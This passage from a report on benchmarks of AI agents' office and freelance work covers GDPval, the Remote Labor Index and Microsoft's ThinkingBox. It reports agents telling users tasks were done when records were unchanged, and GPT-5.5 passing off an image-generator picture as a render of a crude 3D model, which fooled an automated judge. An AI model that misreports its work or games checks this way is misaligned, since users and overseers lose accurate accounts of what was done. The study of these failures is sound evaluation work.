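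Coding also makes up a smaller share of ordinary conversations with Claude. Anthropic classified what people got from its chat product and from Cowork, its agent for general office tasks, but left out its separate coding product. Code and other technical output made up about a sixth of the results. Among work conversations, 20% produced a document or report, the most common result, and 7% produced a draft email.

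In a March study of AI and the labour market, Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure to measure how much of a particular job people hand to Claude, which a share of all sessions cannot show. An O*NET task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and if people use Claude for it enough in their work. Automated use counts in full, and use in which a person works alongside the model counts half. The average for an occupation weights each task by the time people spend on it.

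A clerk might spend 50% of the week matching invoices, 30% drafting emails and 20% on the telephone. If firms have automated the matching, people draft the emails with Claude, and nobody uses Claude for the calls, observed exposure is 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 65%, because the time spent on emails counts at half weight. Weighting by time avoids the problem with importance ratings, but it depends on estimates of how long each task takes.

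Anthropic compares observed exposure with theoretical exposure, which it takes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Theoretical exposure is 94% for computing and 90% for office administration. Observed exposure for computing was only 33%.

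Computer programmers were the most exposed occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry keyers were also near the top, at 67%. The last two are office jobs, which suggests that firms have found uses for Claude in the more repetitive parts of administration. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure.

The 90% is based on a rating of speed, so it does not show that AI could take over that share of office work if firms adopted it faster. A model can halve the time it takes to write to a supplier, but the clerk still has to know which supplier to write to and whether to believe the answer. The ratings also date from early 2023 and rest on guesses about software that hardly existed then, so they may be too low for some tasks and too high for others.

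A model's inability to do a task is only one possible reason why people rarely use it for that task. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills, which the raters considered fully exposed but for which it has seen no use of Claude. The law, a pharmacy's software or a requirement that a person check each refill could explain this. High use is ambiguous too, because the records show that people gave Claude the work but not whether they could use the result without correcting it. The records also leave out use of other companies' models.

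About 9,700 Claude users took part in the linked survey. On average, they said AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests but less than the theoretical ratings imply. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share roughly ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and a sense of the situation. Experienced respondents were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. The respondents are regular Claude users who chose to answer, so they are not a representative sample of office workers, but they know their own jobs better than an outside rater does.

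### Coding and office administration side by side

| | Computer and mathematical work | Office and administrative support |
|---|---|---|
| US workers | 5.2 million | 18.2 million |
| Share of US employment | about 4% | about 12% |
| Share of test examples in the 43 benchmarks | about 45% | about 17% |
| Share of JobBench tasks | 15% | 18% |
| Share of Claude use | about 30% | no figure in the June report |
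| Theoretical exposure | 94% | 90% |

The 12% for office workers is an estimate. Anthropic puts managers at 7% of employment and DeepLearning.AI counts 11 million of them, so 18.2 million office workers would be about 12%. The 45% and 17% shares of test examples assume that both counts are out of the 19,179 examples Wang and colleagues give as their total, which is larger than their sample, presumably because one task can belong to several job families. DeepLearning.AI's count for management does not fit the published 1.4%, so these two shares could be quite inaccurate, but the ratio between them depends only on the two counts.

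The 4% for computing also differs from the 7.6% that Wang and colleagues report. If 5.2 million workers are 7.6% of the total, the total is about 68 million, less than half of US employment. Wang and colleagues may have counted only the digital part of each job. Office administration has slightly more than its share of test examples when compared with all employment, because most physical work has almost none, but it would have less than its share when compared with the smaller total.

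Coding makes up a far larger share of both the tests and actual use than it does of employment. Testing and use probably reinforce each other, because developers improve what they can measure and people use models for what the models do well. Programmers were also among the first to try the tools, and they can check the results far more easily than an office manager can check how a model handled a hundred supplier disputes.

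## GDPval: professional documents judged against human experts

Checking office work usually takes someone who knows the job. For GDPval, OpenAI recruited experienced professionals to write the tasks and judge the results. The best models now do very well on it, so readers need to know what the judges compare.

### How OpenAI built the test

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, the researchers took the occupations with the highest total wages and kept those in which at least 60% of the work was digital. GPT-4o classified which tasks were digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, registered nurses, order clerks and concierges, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

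The task writers had worked in these occupations for 14 years on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the writer's finished work. A professional needs about seven hours to complete a task. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation.

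To grade a model, OpenAI gave another professional from the same occupation the request and files, and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In the main experiment, each model did each of the 220 tasks three times and three people judged each attempt, which makes nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

The judges could sometimes guess which work came from an AI. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Judges also differed in taste. Two experts who assessed the same work agreed about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner.

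### A manual for golf-club concierges

The team's conference poster on *GDPval* reproduces one of the public tasks. The model plays a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii that lets new and prospective members stay on the property before they buy or build a home there. It has to write a manual on how to reserve these stays, which the other concierges will use as their official reference. The manual must be a PDF with screenshots and professional branding, suitable for print and screen.

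The request comes with two Word files, one listing the steps for making a reservation and the other containing the screenshots. The model therefore mostly has to organise and lay out material that somebody at the club has already collected. A concierge without those files would have to work out the procedure from the booking software, and probably ask a colleague about unusual cases.

A judge then opens the model's PDF and the human concierge's PDF without knowing which is which. The judge might mark one down for skipping a step, putting a screenshot next to the wrong instruction, or letting text run off the page. The judge records a win, tie or loss for the model and explains the verdict in writing. Three attempts and three judges give nine verdicts on this task. Four wins, one tie and four losses, for example, would be a win-or-tie rate of 56%. The judges don't test whether a new concierge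 could make a reservation using either document.

### From 48% to 85%

| Date | Best model with an official score | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The February figure comes from Brand and Burnham, who break it down into 60% wins and 14% ties. The April figure is from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which also reports 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offers for harder questions, scored 82.3%, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5. With 220 tasks, a gap of two or three points may be due to chance. GDPval is also getting too easy to rank the leading models.

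OpenAI has since stopped featuring the win-or-tie rate. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, and *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, don't include it, so April's 84.9% is the latest figure.

The 84.9% means that judges preferred the professional's version in about 15% of comparisons, not that 85% of the documents were correct. A model wins by doing better than one person's attempt, which may contain mistakes, and a losing document may still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate work on which GPT-5 had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of the ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

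Appearance also affects the score. In 2025 Claude did best on layout and visual polish, while GPT-5 was more accurate but lost mainly because of its formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When the researchers told it to turn its pages into images and check them before finishing, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of the progress since then may come from tidier documents, which are useful to a firm but not evidence of better judgment.

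### Ratings that compare models with each other

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs OpenAI's public tasks under the name GDPval-AA. An AI judge compares two models' work without using the professionals' documents. The company turns the results into Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict how often one player will beat another.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the top rating, 1866, in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The scale fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual chess formula, a lead of 266 points implies winning about 82% of comparisons. This is a win rate against DeepSeek's model, whereas an official GDPval score measures a model against human professionals.

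The same model's rating can also differ between versions of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 1932 for Claude Fable 5 in June, but the model scored about 1760 in OpenAI's July table, which used a revised version of GDPval-AA.

*AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a private benchmark from Artificial Analysis that is closer to office life. It has 91 tasks in four projects that each span several weeks, with thousands of files in total. Its Elo rating combines a rubric with comparisons between models on quality of analysis and presentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in early December with 1811, but that rating doesn't show how many of the tasks it did acceptably. Although the projects span weeks, the model does each task in a separate run and never has to build on its own earlier work.

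### What the tasks leave out

GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, a company's own software or communication between people. These exclusions cover almost everything that makes an accounts-payable clerk's job hard to hand over. Patwardhan and colleagues list them as limitations, and the published tasks touch only 14% of the O*NET tasks they counted.

Brand and Burnham consider GDPval's realism limited because its tasks are self-contained, like those in the other benchmarks they reviewed, and give the model no irrelevant files to sort through. They add that removing confidential details may have made the data simpler than a real firm's. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has now passed. One task is to write an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once those six months are over.

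OpenAI tested less complete requests by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5, a 2025 model, did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better at filling routine gaps and at asking questions when the answer could change the result. Newer models may therefore lose less from a vague request, though they couldn't ask questions in GDPval.

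### What delegation saves

Much office work does arrive as a well-defined request, however. A law partner asks an associate for a memo, or a manager sends a spreadsheet and wants a report by Friday. The professionals who judged GDPval considered 89% of its tasks about as well specified as they would expect at work. An agent that can handle such requests may save a lot of time even if it could never run the office.

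Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much. They assumed that a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4 minutes to do a task, reviewing its output took 109 minutes, and a professional working alone took 404 minutes. If the professional redoes the task whenever the output falls short, GPT-5's win rate of 39% gives an expected total of about 360 minutes, 11% less than working alone. Leaving out the review and rework would make GPT-5 seem 90 times as fast as the professional. With GPT-4o, an older model with a win rate of 12.5%, the same process would have taken longer than the professional working alone.

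If a newer model succeeded 85% of the time and nothing else changed, the expected time would fall to about 174 minutes, less than half of what the professional needs alone. Reviewing would take 109 of those minutes. Brand and Burnham likewise expect people to spend more of their day checking AI work. The formula leaves out the time needed to write the request and gather the files, but it also leaves out the review that a human colleague's draft would need.

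OpenAI reports savings of this kind in its own offices. Its finance staff used its Codex agent to help review 24,771 tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. Its communications team tested an agent that handles low-risk speaking requests automatically and sends riskier ones to a person. OpenAI is describing its own product, but in both accounts people had divided the work so that an agent could do part of it.

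### The price of a rare, serious mistake

The savings estimate doesn't include the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge, but they did measure how often such mistakes occurred. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 documents that lost their comparisons as catastrophic, meaning that they would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. The paper's examples include insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly one in 55 of all its documents was catastrophic.

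GDPval doesn't estimate the cost of these mistakes, but its other figures can be used to calculate how large a loss would cancel the savings from using the model. Including review and rework, GPT-5 lowered the average cost of a task from $361 to about $306. That saves $55 per task, or about $3,000 over 55 tasks, in which about one catastrophic mistake would be expected. If the reviewer missed every such mistake, an average loss of more than $3,000 per mistake would cancel the saving. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten, the break-even loss would be about $30,000 per missed mistake. Paying one large fraudulent invoice could cost more than that.

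Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but the win-or-tie rate does not measure this, because a dangerous document and a slightly dull one each count as one loss.

### Cluttered files and specialist software

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers only banking, consulting and law, but its files are messier than GDPval's. Each of its 480 tasks takes an expert about two hours. In one, the model must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as EU privacy law defines it. The folder contains the facts of the breach and articles about the law, along with material on an unrelated client and on privacy laws outside the EU.

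The best score on APEX-Agents in February 2026 was 30%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, and Brand and Burnham suspected that the benchmark's awkward scaffold was holding scores down. APEX-Agents also used language models to make its tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of the three professions.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is much broader. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, from 55 fields of digital work. Many of the projects had taken days or weeks. The agent works on a virtual computer and may need specialist programs, such as 3D-modelling software. In most cases a script compares its work with the expert's. Many tasks also have a minimum condition, such as producing a file that opens without errors, and an agent that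 fails it scores zero.

The public tasks fall into three overlapping tiers. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, had the best overall result in the paper:

| Tier | Tasks | Fully passed | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term: agents can already do part of the work | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum: at least one task from every field | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam: the hardest projects | 38 | 0% | 11.2% |

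Overall, it fully passed 24% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate also depended on the coding tool it ran in, at 13.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of its failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The model often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have used specialist software.

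Scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark. It passed 45.9% of 122 tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the tasks. On the previous version, Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. It is therefore better to compare the paper's 24% with the 38.2%, and that is still fast progress for a few months.

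### Why broad tests give such different numbers

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 24% on Agents' Last Exam, so the age of the models tested can't alone explain the difference in scores. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of 79 benchmarks, points out that testers have to decide which result to inspect, which of its properties to judge and how to judge them. The three broad tests differ in these decisions as well as in their tasks.

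| Test | Files the agent gets | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only what it needs | An expert likes the work at least as much as a professional's | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | What it needs, among unrelated files | An AI grader finds the required facts | 30% (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | The project's files, often with specialist software | The work earns full marks against the expert's reference | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026) |

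Suppose an agent prepares a report on twenty unpaid invoices and gets one amount wrong. A GDPval judge might still prefer it to a human's report that was harder to read. If Agents' Last Exam gave equal credit for each invoice, the report would score 95% but would not pass.

Announcements don't always make clear whether a figure is a pass rate or an average score with partial credit. OpenAI's launch table lists GPT-6 Astra at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the older version, 59.3% is the model's average score with partial credit, and its pass rate is 34.2%.

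The choice of tasks matters as much as the grading. OpenAI wanted tasks representative of each occupation, while Mercor made its tasks harder on purpose and the Berkeley team reserved a tier for tasks that almost no agent can pass. GPT-5.5's result on Agents' Last Exam could have ranged from zero to 38%, depending on the mix of tiers. As with SWE-CoWork, a low score doesn't show that people would do better, since the agents had at most five hours for projects that often took professionals days.

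A firm that wants first drafts for an employee to correct will learn more from GDPval. For a payment run, where the total must be exactly right, the share of tasks passed in full is more relevant.

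## The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

A client who hires a freelancer usually wants a finished product, such as an animated advertisement or a set of floor plans. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 240 such jobs. Most of the researchers work for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, or Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

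### What the projects are

Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the version a professional produced. Most projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The researchers commissioned a few others or found them online.

The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because of a few very large jobs, one of them 450 hours long. The freelancers reported these figures themselves. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, so models are much less likely to have seen them in training than the public bug reports in SWE-bench.

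The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 job categories. The largest of these include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and game development. One client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone, and another wants a web game in which falling objects merge.

The Remote Labor Index excludes work that couldn't be turned into a fixed test. That rules out jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring, jobs that require a team, such as project management, open-ended roles, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These rules removed customer service and recruiting entirely. Bookkeeping was eligible, but the final set contains no bookkeeping projects. The closest projects to an accounts-payable clerk's job are data entry, data extraction and market research, so even a very high automation rate would be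 weak evidence that models can automate office administration.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out content writing and related categories because models could already do many of those projects, and this makes the benchmark harder. It also leaves out work with clients and teams, which probably makes it easier. An automation rate of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work, or even of the work on Upwork.

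### What the judges decide

Three people judge each piece of AI work separately, and the majority decides. They read the brief, look through the AI's and the freelancer's files, and choose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work, the AI's work is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, or it does so and is also better overall. A project counts as automated if it receives either of the last two verdicts.

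The researchers first tried grading with rubrics, but a design could meet every requirement and still look unprofessional. They told judges to excuse any minor flaw or omission in the AI's work that the freelancer's version also had. Judges had about 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fault serious enough to fail the work.

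The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement is easy when almost every project fails. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the projects would agree on about 95% of them. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a random check of 50 projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the verdicts become harder to decide.

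### From six projects to ninety-nine

| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own agent |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Claude Code with added tools and an AI critic, up to 24 hours and $150 per project |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | High effort, scaffold and budget not stated |

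The six projects that Manus, a general-purpose agent, completed in 2025 were small, worth a total of $1,720 out of about $144,000 for the whole set. Across all the agents tested that year, judges found poor quality in 46% of the work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Agents sometimes delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes.

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on the 218 projects that judges had scored before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 of all 240 projects, so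 the judges presumably scored the remaining 22 once access returned.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% comes from Anthropic's comparison table, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and Fable 5.1 at 17.9%. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

### How much of the rise came from the models

Between 2025 and July 2026 the testers changed the models and also gave them far more time and resources. In 2025 the agents that operated a computer had one hour per session by default. The average piece of AI work cost $2.34 to produce, and none cost more than $30. In July 2026 each project could run for 24 hours, with a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more per word processed. The agents worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and could click and type in those programs as well as issue text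 commands.

The testers also added a worker-critic loop. One agent does the project, and another opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising its work in response until the critic accepts it or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety found the loop especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

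It did not publish a score for an older model under the new conditions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% came from those conditions and how much from better models. But we can roughly limit the conditions' share. If they explain the entire step from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, they doubled the rate, from 4.17% to 8.3%. The switch to Fable 5 nearly doubled it again. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit and the same kind of critic, so the main difference apart from the model was Fable 5's larger budget.

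The latest jump seems even more likely to come from a better model. Fable 5.2 scored 23 points higher than Fable 5.1 in the same table. More computing effort is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic reports Fable 5.1's score at the highest effort setting available and Fable 5.2's at "high", which is below the top setting. This comparison assumes that both models had the same scaffold and budget.

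If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's fee of $633. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would have been about $363. Actual spending was lower because the testers chose a limit that most projects would not reach. But a client would also have to work out which results were acceptable.

### An automated judge and a fake bathroom

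Three human judges per project are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. This judging agent opened the AI's files and the freelancer's in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the work by four earlier agents, and the Center adjusted the judging agent's single pass mark until it accepted about the same share of that work.

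They then used the judge, without changing the pass mark, on two newer models.

| Model (July 2026 results) | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 more than twofold. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer could use it to check whether a new model is better than the last one, but its scores are too inflated for a firm to use in deciding which work is good enough to send to a client.

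One of GPT-5.5's projects helps explain the error. The client wanted a bathroom redesigned and supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The client asked for realistic pictures of the new room, called renders, and the 3D model behind them. A designer normally builds the model at the room's true dimensions and uses software to compute the renders from it. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and misshapen, but its picture of the bathroom looked good because it came from an image generator.

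Someone who looked only at the picture might accept the work. The fault shows up when a reviewer opens the 3D file in design software and compares the shapes, and today's agents are still weak at operating such software. An automated judge therefore has much the same weaknesses as the agents it evaluates. This mattered less with earlier agents, because corrupted files and eight-second videos are easy to reject without 3D design skills.

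The worker-critic loop may have added to the problem. An AI critic had already reviewed the newer models' work and requested changes until it approved the result. The remaining faults were therefore more likely to be ones that an AI cannot detect, and the automated judge would tend to miss them too. The Center for AI Safety does not test this explanation, but it would matter to any company that has one model check another's work. If an accounts-payable agent revises a payment report until a checking agent approves it, that approval is no longer independent evidence that the payments are right.

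Anthropic does not say beside its table who graded Fable 5.2, and it refers readers to the model's system card, a technical report, for its methods. If Anthropic used a judge as generous as this one, the model's true rate could be well under 20%.

Human judges probably graded the table's four scores for the index, so the 41.3% is probably comparable with the earlier scores. All four match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so the test apparently covered the full set. Most of those projects are private, so the index's makers probably took part. Scale's researchers run the human grading for the index and invite developers to submit models. Fable 5.1's 17.9% is also close to the 15.8% that human judges gave Fable 5. If a lenient automated judge had inflated Fable 5.1's score two- or threefold, its real score would be about 6% to 8%, or half that of the model it replaced, which seems unlikely.

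### Longer projects were not harder

METR, the group that asked maintainers to review AI fixes, has a popular way of summarising how capable a model is. It calls the measure a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, however quickly the model works. To find it, METR compares how long people take on a range of tasks with how often the model succeeds at each, and fits a curve. The curve can be written as:

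chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and s is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR developed the measure mainly on software tasks, which it suits because longer programming jobs usually have more steps that can go wrong.

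The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on freelance projects, but it didn't fit because models succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. A time horizon means very little unless success falls as projects get longer. Suppose a model completes 15.8% of projects that take a person 11.5 hours, the index's median length. If s is 1, the formula gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. If s is 0.1, which makes the curve almost flat, the horizon is about two thousandths of a second.

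How long a project takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model, because the projects vary so much. A model produces an illustration in minutes, while a person may need all day. Current models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a trained musician, or playtest a fast-moving game. Within a single field, longer projects might still be harder. The Center for AI Safety acknowledges that the pattern could also change as models improve, and it has not published the same analysis for Fable 5.2.

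On this evidence, a manager can't assume that a model able to finish a twelve-hour design project can also handle a five-minute query from a supplier just because the query is a shorter job.

### Is the freelance market changing?

If models can do a growing share of freelance projects, clients might hire fewer freelancers or pay them less. Upwork's records show some of this, mostly in kinds of work the index barely covers.

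*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) follows 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares job categories more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7% relative to a category with no exposure. In the last four quarters, the gap was 9.6%.

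In exposed categories, a freelancer's education, experience and past ratings also became less useful for predicting who got work, while price became more useful. Demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers, though this was clear only in the last year of the data. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as AI making clients see freelancers as more interchangeable. The sample includes only people who had work in 2022 and still had a visible profile in 2026, so it leaves out newcomers and anyone who closed their account.

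The study's exposure scores come from the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Anthropic used, in a version that counts only what a language model can speed up without extra software. Translation scores 0.80 and most writing 0.615. Graphic design and audio production score zero, and 3D modelling scores 0.18. Much of the index's work therefore falls in the group that Siddiq and Zhang treat as almost untouched by AI. If image generators had taken jobs from graphic designers, the study would not show those losses as an effect of AI, and they would make the fall in translation look smaller by comparison.

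The Remote Labor Index excludes writing categories because models could already do so much of that work, and those categories are among the most exposed in this study. So the index could stand at 2.5% in 2025 even though AI was already reducing demand for some freelancers.

Small freelance jobs also show signs of decline. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. The index's median project, at $200, is within that range. The article also reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. But the whole market fell by 19.1%, so AI's effect on beginners' work is hard to separate from a general decline. More people may also be competing for the remaining jobs. According to Upwork (2026), the share of skilled US knowledge workers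 who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November, found larger budgets for freelance projects related to AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same kind of work and the same month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The projects seem to be bigger, with little extra pay for each hour. These comparisons between postings don't show that AI caused the difference, and they leave out the jobs that clients no longer post because they use a model instead.

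None of these figures can show the effect of the newest models. Siddiq and Zhang's contract data ends in March 2026 and the OpenAI study's price data ends in April, when the best published score on the index was no higher than about 4%. If animators or 3D modellers are now losing work to Fable 5.2, the loss will appear only in later data.

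## ThinkingBox: the same business task run twenty times

A firm's routine requests come back every day, whereas a freelance project has to succeed only once. An agent that changes a hotel booking correctly one day may get the same request wrong the next. ThinkingBox, a test environment that Microsoft released in August 2026, measures this consistency by giving an agent the same business task twenty times and checking the company's records after each run.

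### A guest asks for a quiet room

In one task, a guest who has booked two nights with a fictional hotel chain asks the support agent for a quiet room and gives no other details. The booking's special requests field is empty, and an earlier support ticket about the same request is still open.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, print a complete run in which GPT-5.4 passed this task. The model searched the hotel's policies and learned that the hotel doesn't charge for a quiet room but can't guarantee one. It asked for the booking reference and email address, then looked up the booking, the guest's profile and the open ticket. It entered "quiet room" in the booking and marked the ticket as solved. Finally, it told the guest that it had added the request and the hotel would do its best.

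If the agent had sent that last message without changing the booking, the guest wouldn't have noticed until check-in. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with this kind of failure. To catch it, the test compares the booking and the ticket with the records that a correct run would leave. A language model also checks whether the closing message warned the guest that the room isn't guaranteed. The agent can take the steps in any order, and it can look something up twice.

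In Microsoft's published example, the required entry is a quiet room away from elevators and ice machines, which the guest mentions only if asked. GPT-5.4 never asked, entered two words and passed, so the actual test is apparently more lenient than the example. The model had also opened the guest's profile, which describes a light sleeper who prefers rooms away from elevators.

### Runs that only look finished

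The agent that never changes the booking is invented, but real runs failed in the same way. In one, an employee of a fictional bank had read-only access to an internal program and wanted permission to make changes in it. The agent tried to grant the new access and got an error because the employee already had access. It should have removed the old access, granted the new access and recorded the change in a ticket. It did none of this, but told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly."

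Li and colleagues checked how many of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models had appeared complete. In 85%, the agent ended normally with a closing message that asked no further question. In 67%, the agent had also used a tool that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error. Some closing messages may have been honest refusals, but the records were still wrong. A manager who read only the conversations would have missed most of the failures.

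Checking the records also misses some errors. In 477 of the 507 tasks, the closing message doesn't affect the result, so an agent that refunds the right amount but tells the customer the wrong one still passes.

### 507 tasks at five invented companies

The tasks are set at a retailer, a hotel chain, a car insurer, an online bank and a consulting firm, with about 100 at each. At the first three, the agent mostly serves customers, and at the other two it helps employees with computer access, equipment, expenses or training. The researchers modelled the tasks on confidential support cases from real companies and invented all the names and records. They don't claim the mix is typical of office work.

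Each company has a rulebook, ranging from 945 words at the retailer to 3,684 at the hotel chain. A retail task takes 4.4 actions on average and a hotel task 8.8. These tasks are much smaller than a SWE-CoWork assignment and closer to the short jobs a payables clerk does.

Unlike in GDPval, the agent can ask questions. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee and gives out facts from a list when asked, replying up to ten times. It is always cooperative and sticks to one goal, whereas real customers sometimes forget their booking numbers or change their minds. Each task has only one acceptable final state, so the benchmark leaves out cases where two sensible clerks might reach different decisions.

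The software restores the original records before every run, so a refund in one attempt can't affect the next. But the simulated customer's wording may vary, so the twenty runs test how the agent handles small differences in conversation as well as the randomness in its own output.

The simulated customer sometimes makes things up. Two AI judges flagged about 6% of its replies for claims that neither its instructions nor the conversation supported. Human reviewers checked a sample of those flags and agreed with about half. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5 but 24% with the older GPT-5.2, so the simulated customer's errors may have caused some of the failures.

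### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose an agent tries one task n times and succeeds c times. Its scores on that task are:

pass@1 = c ÷ n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

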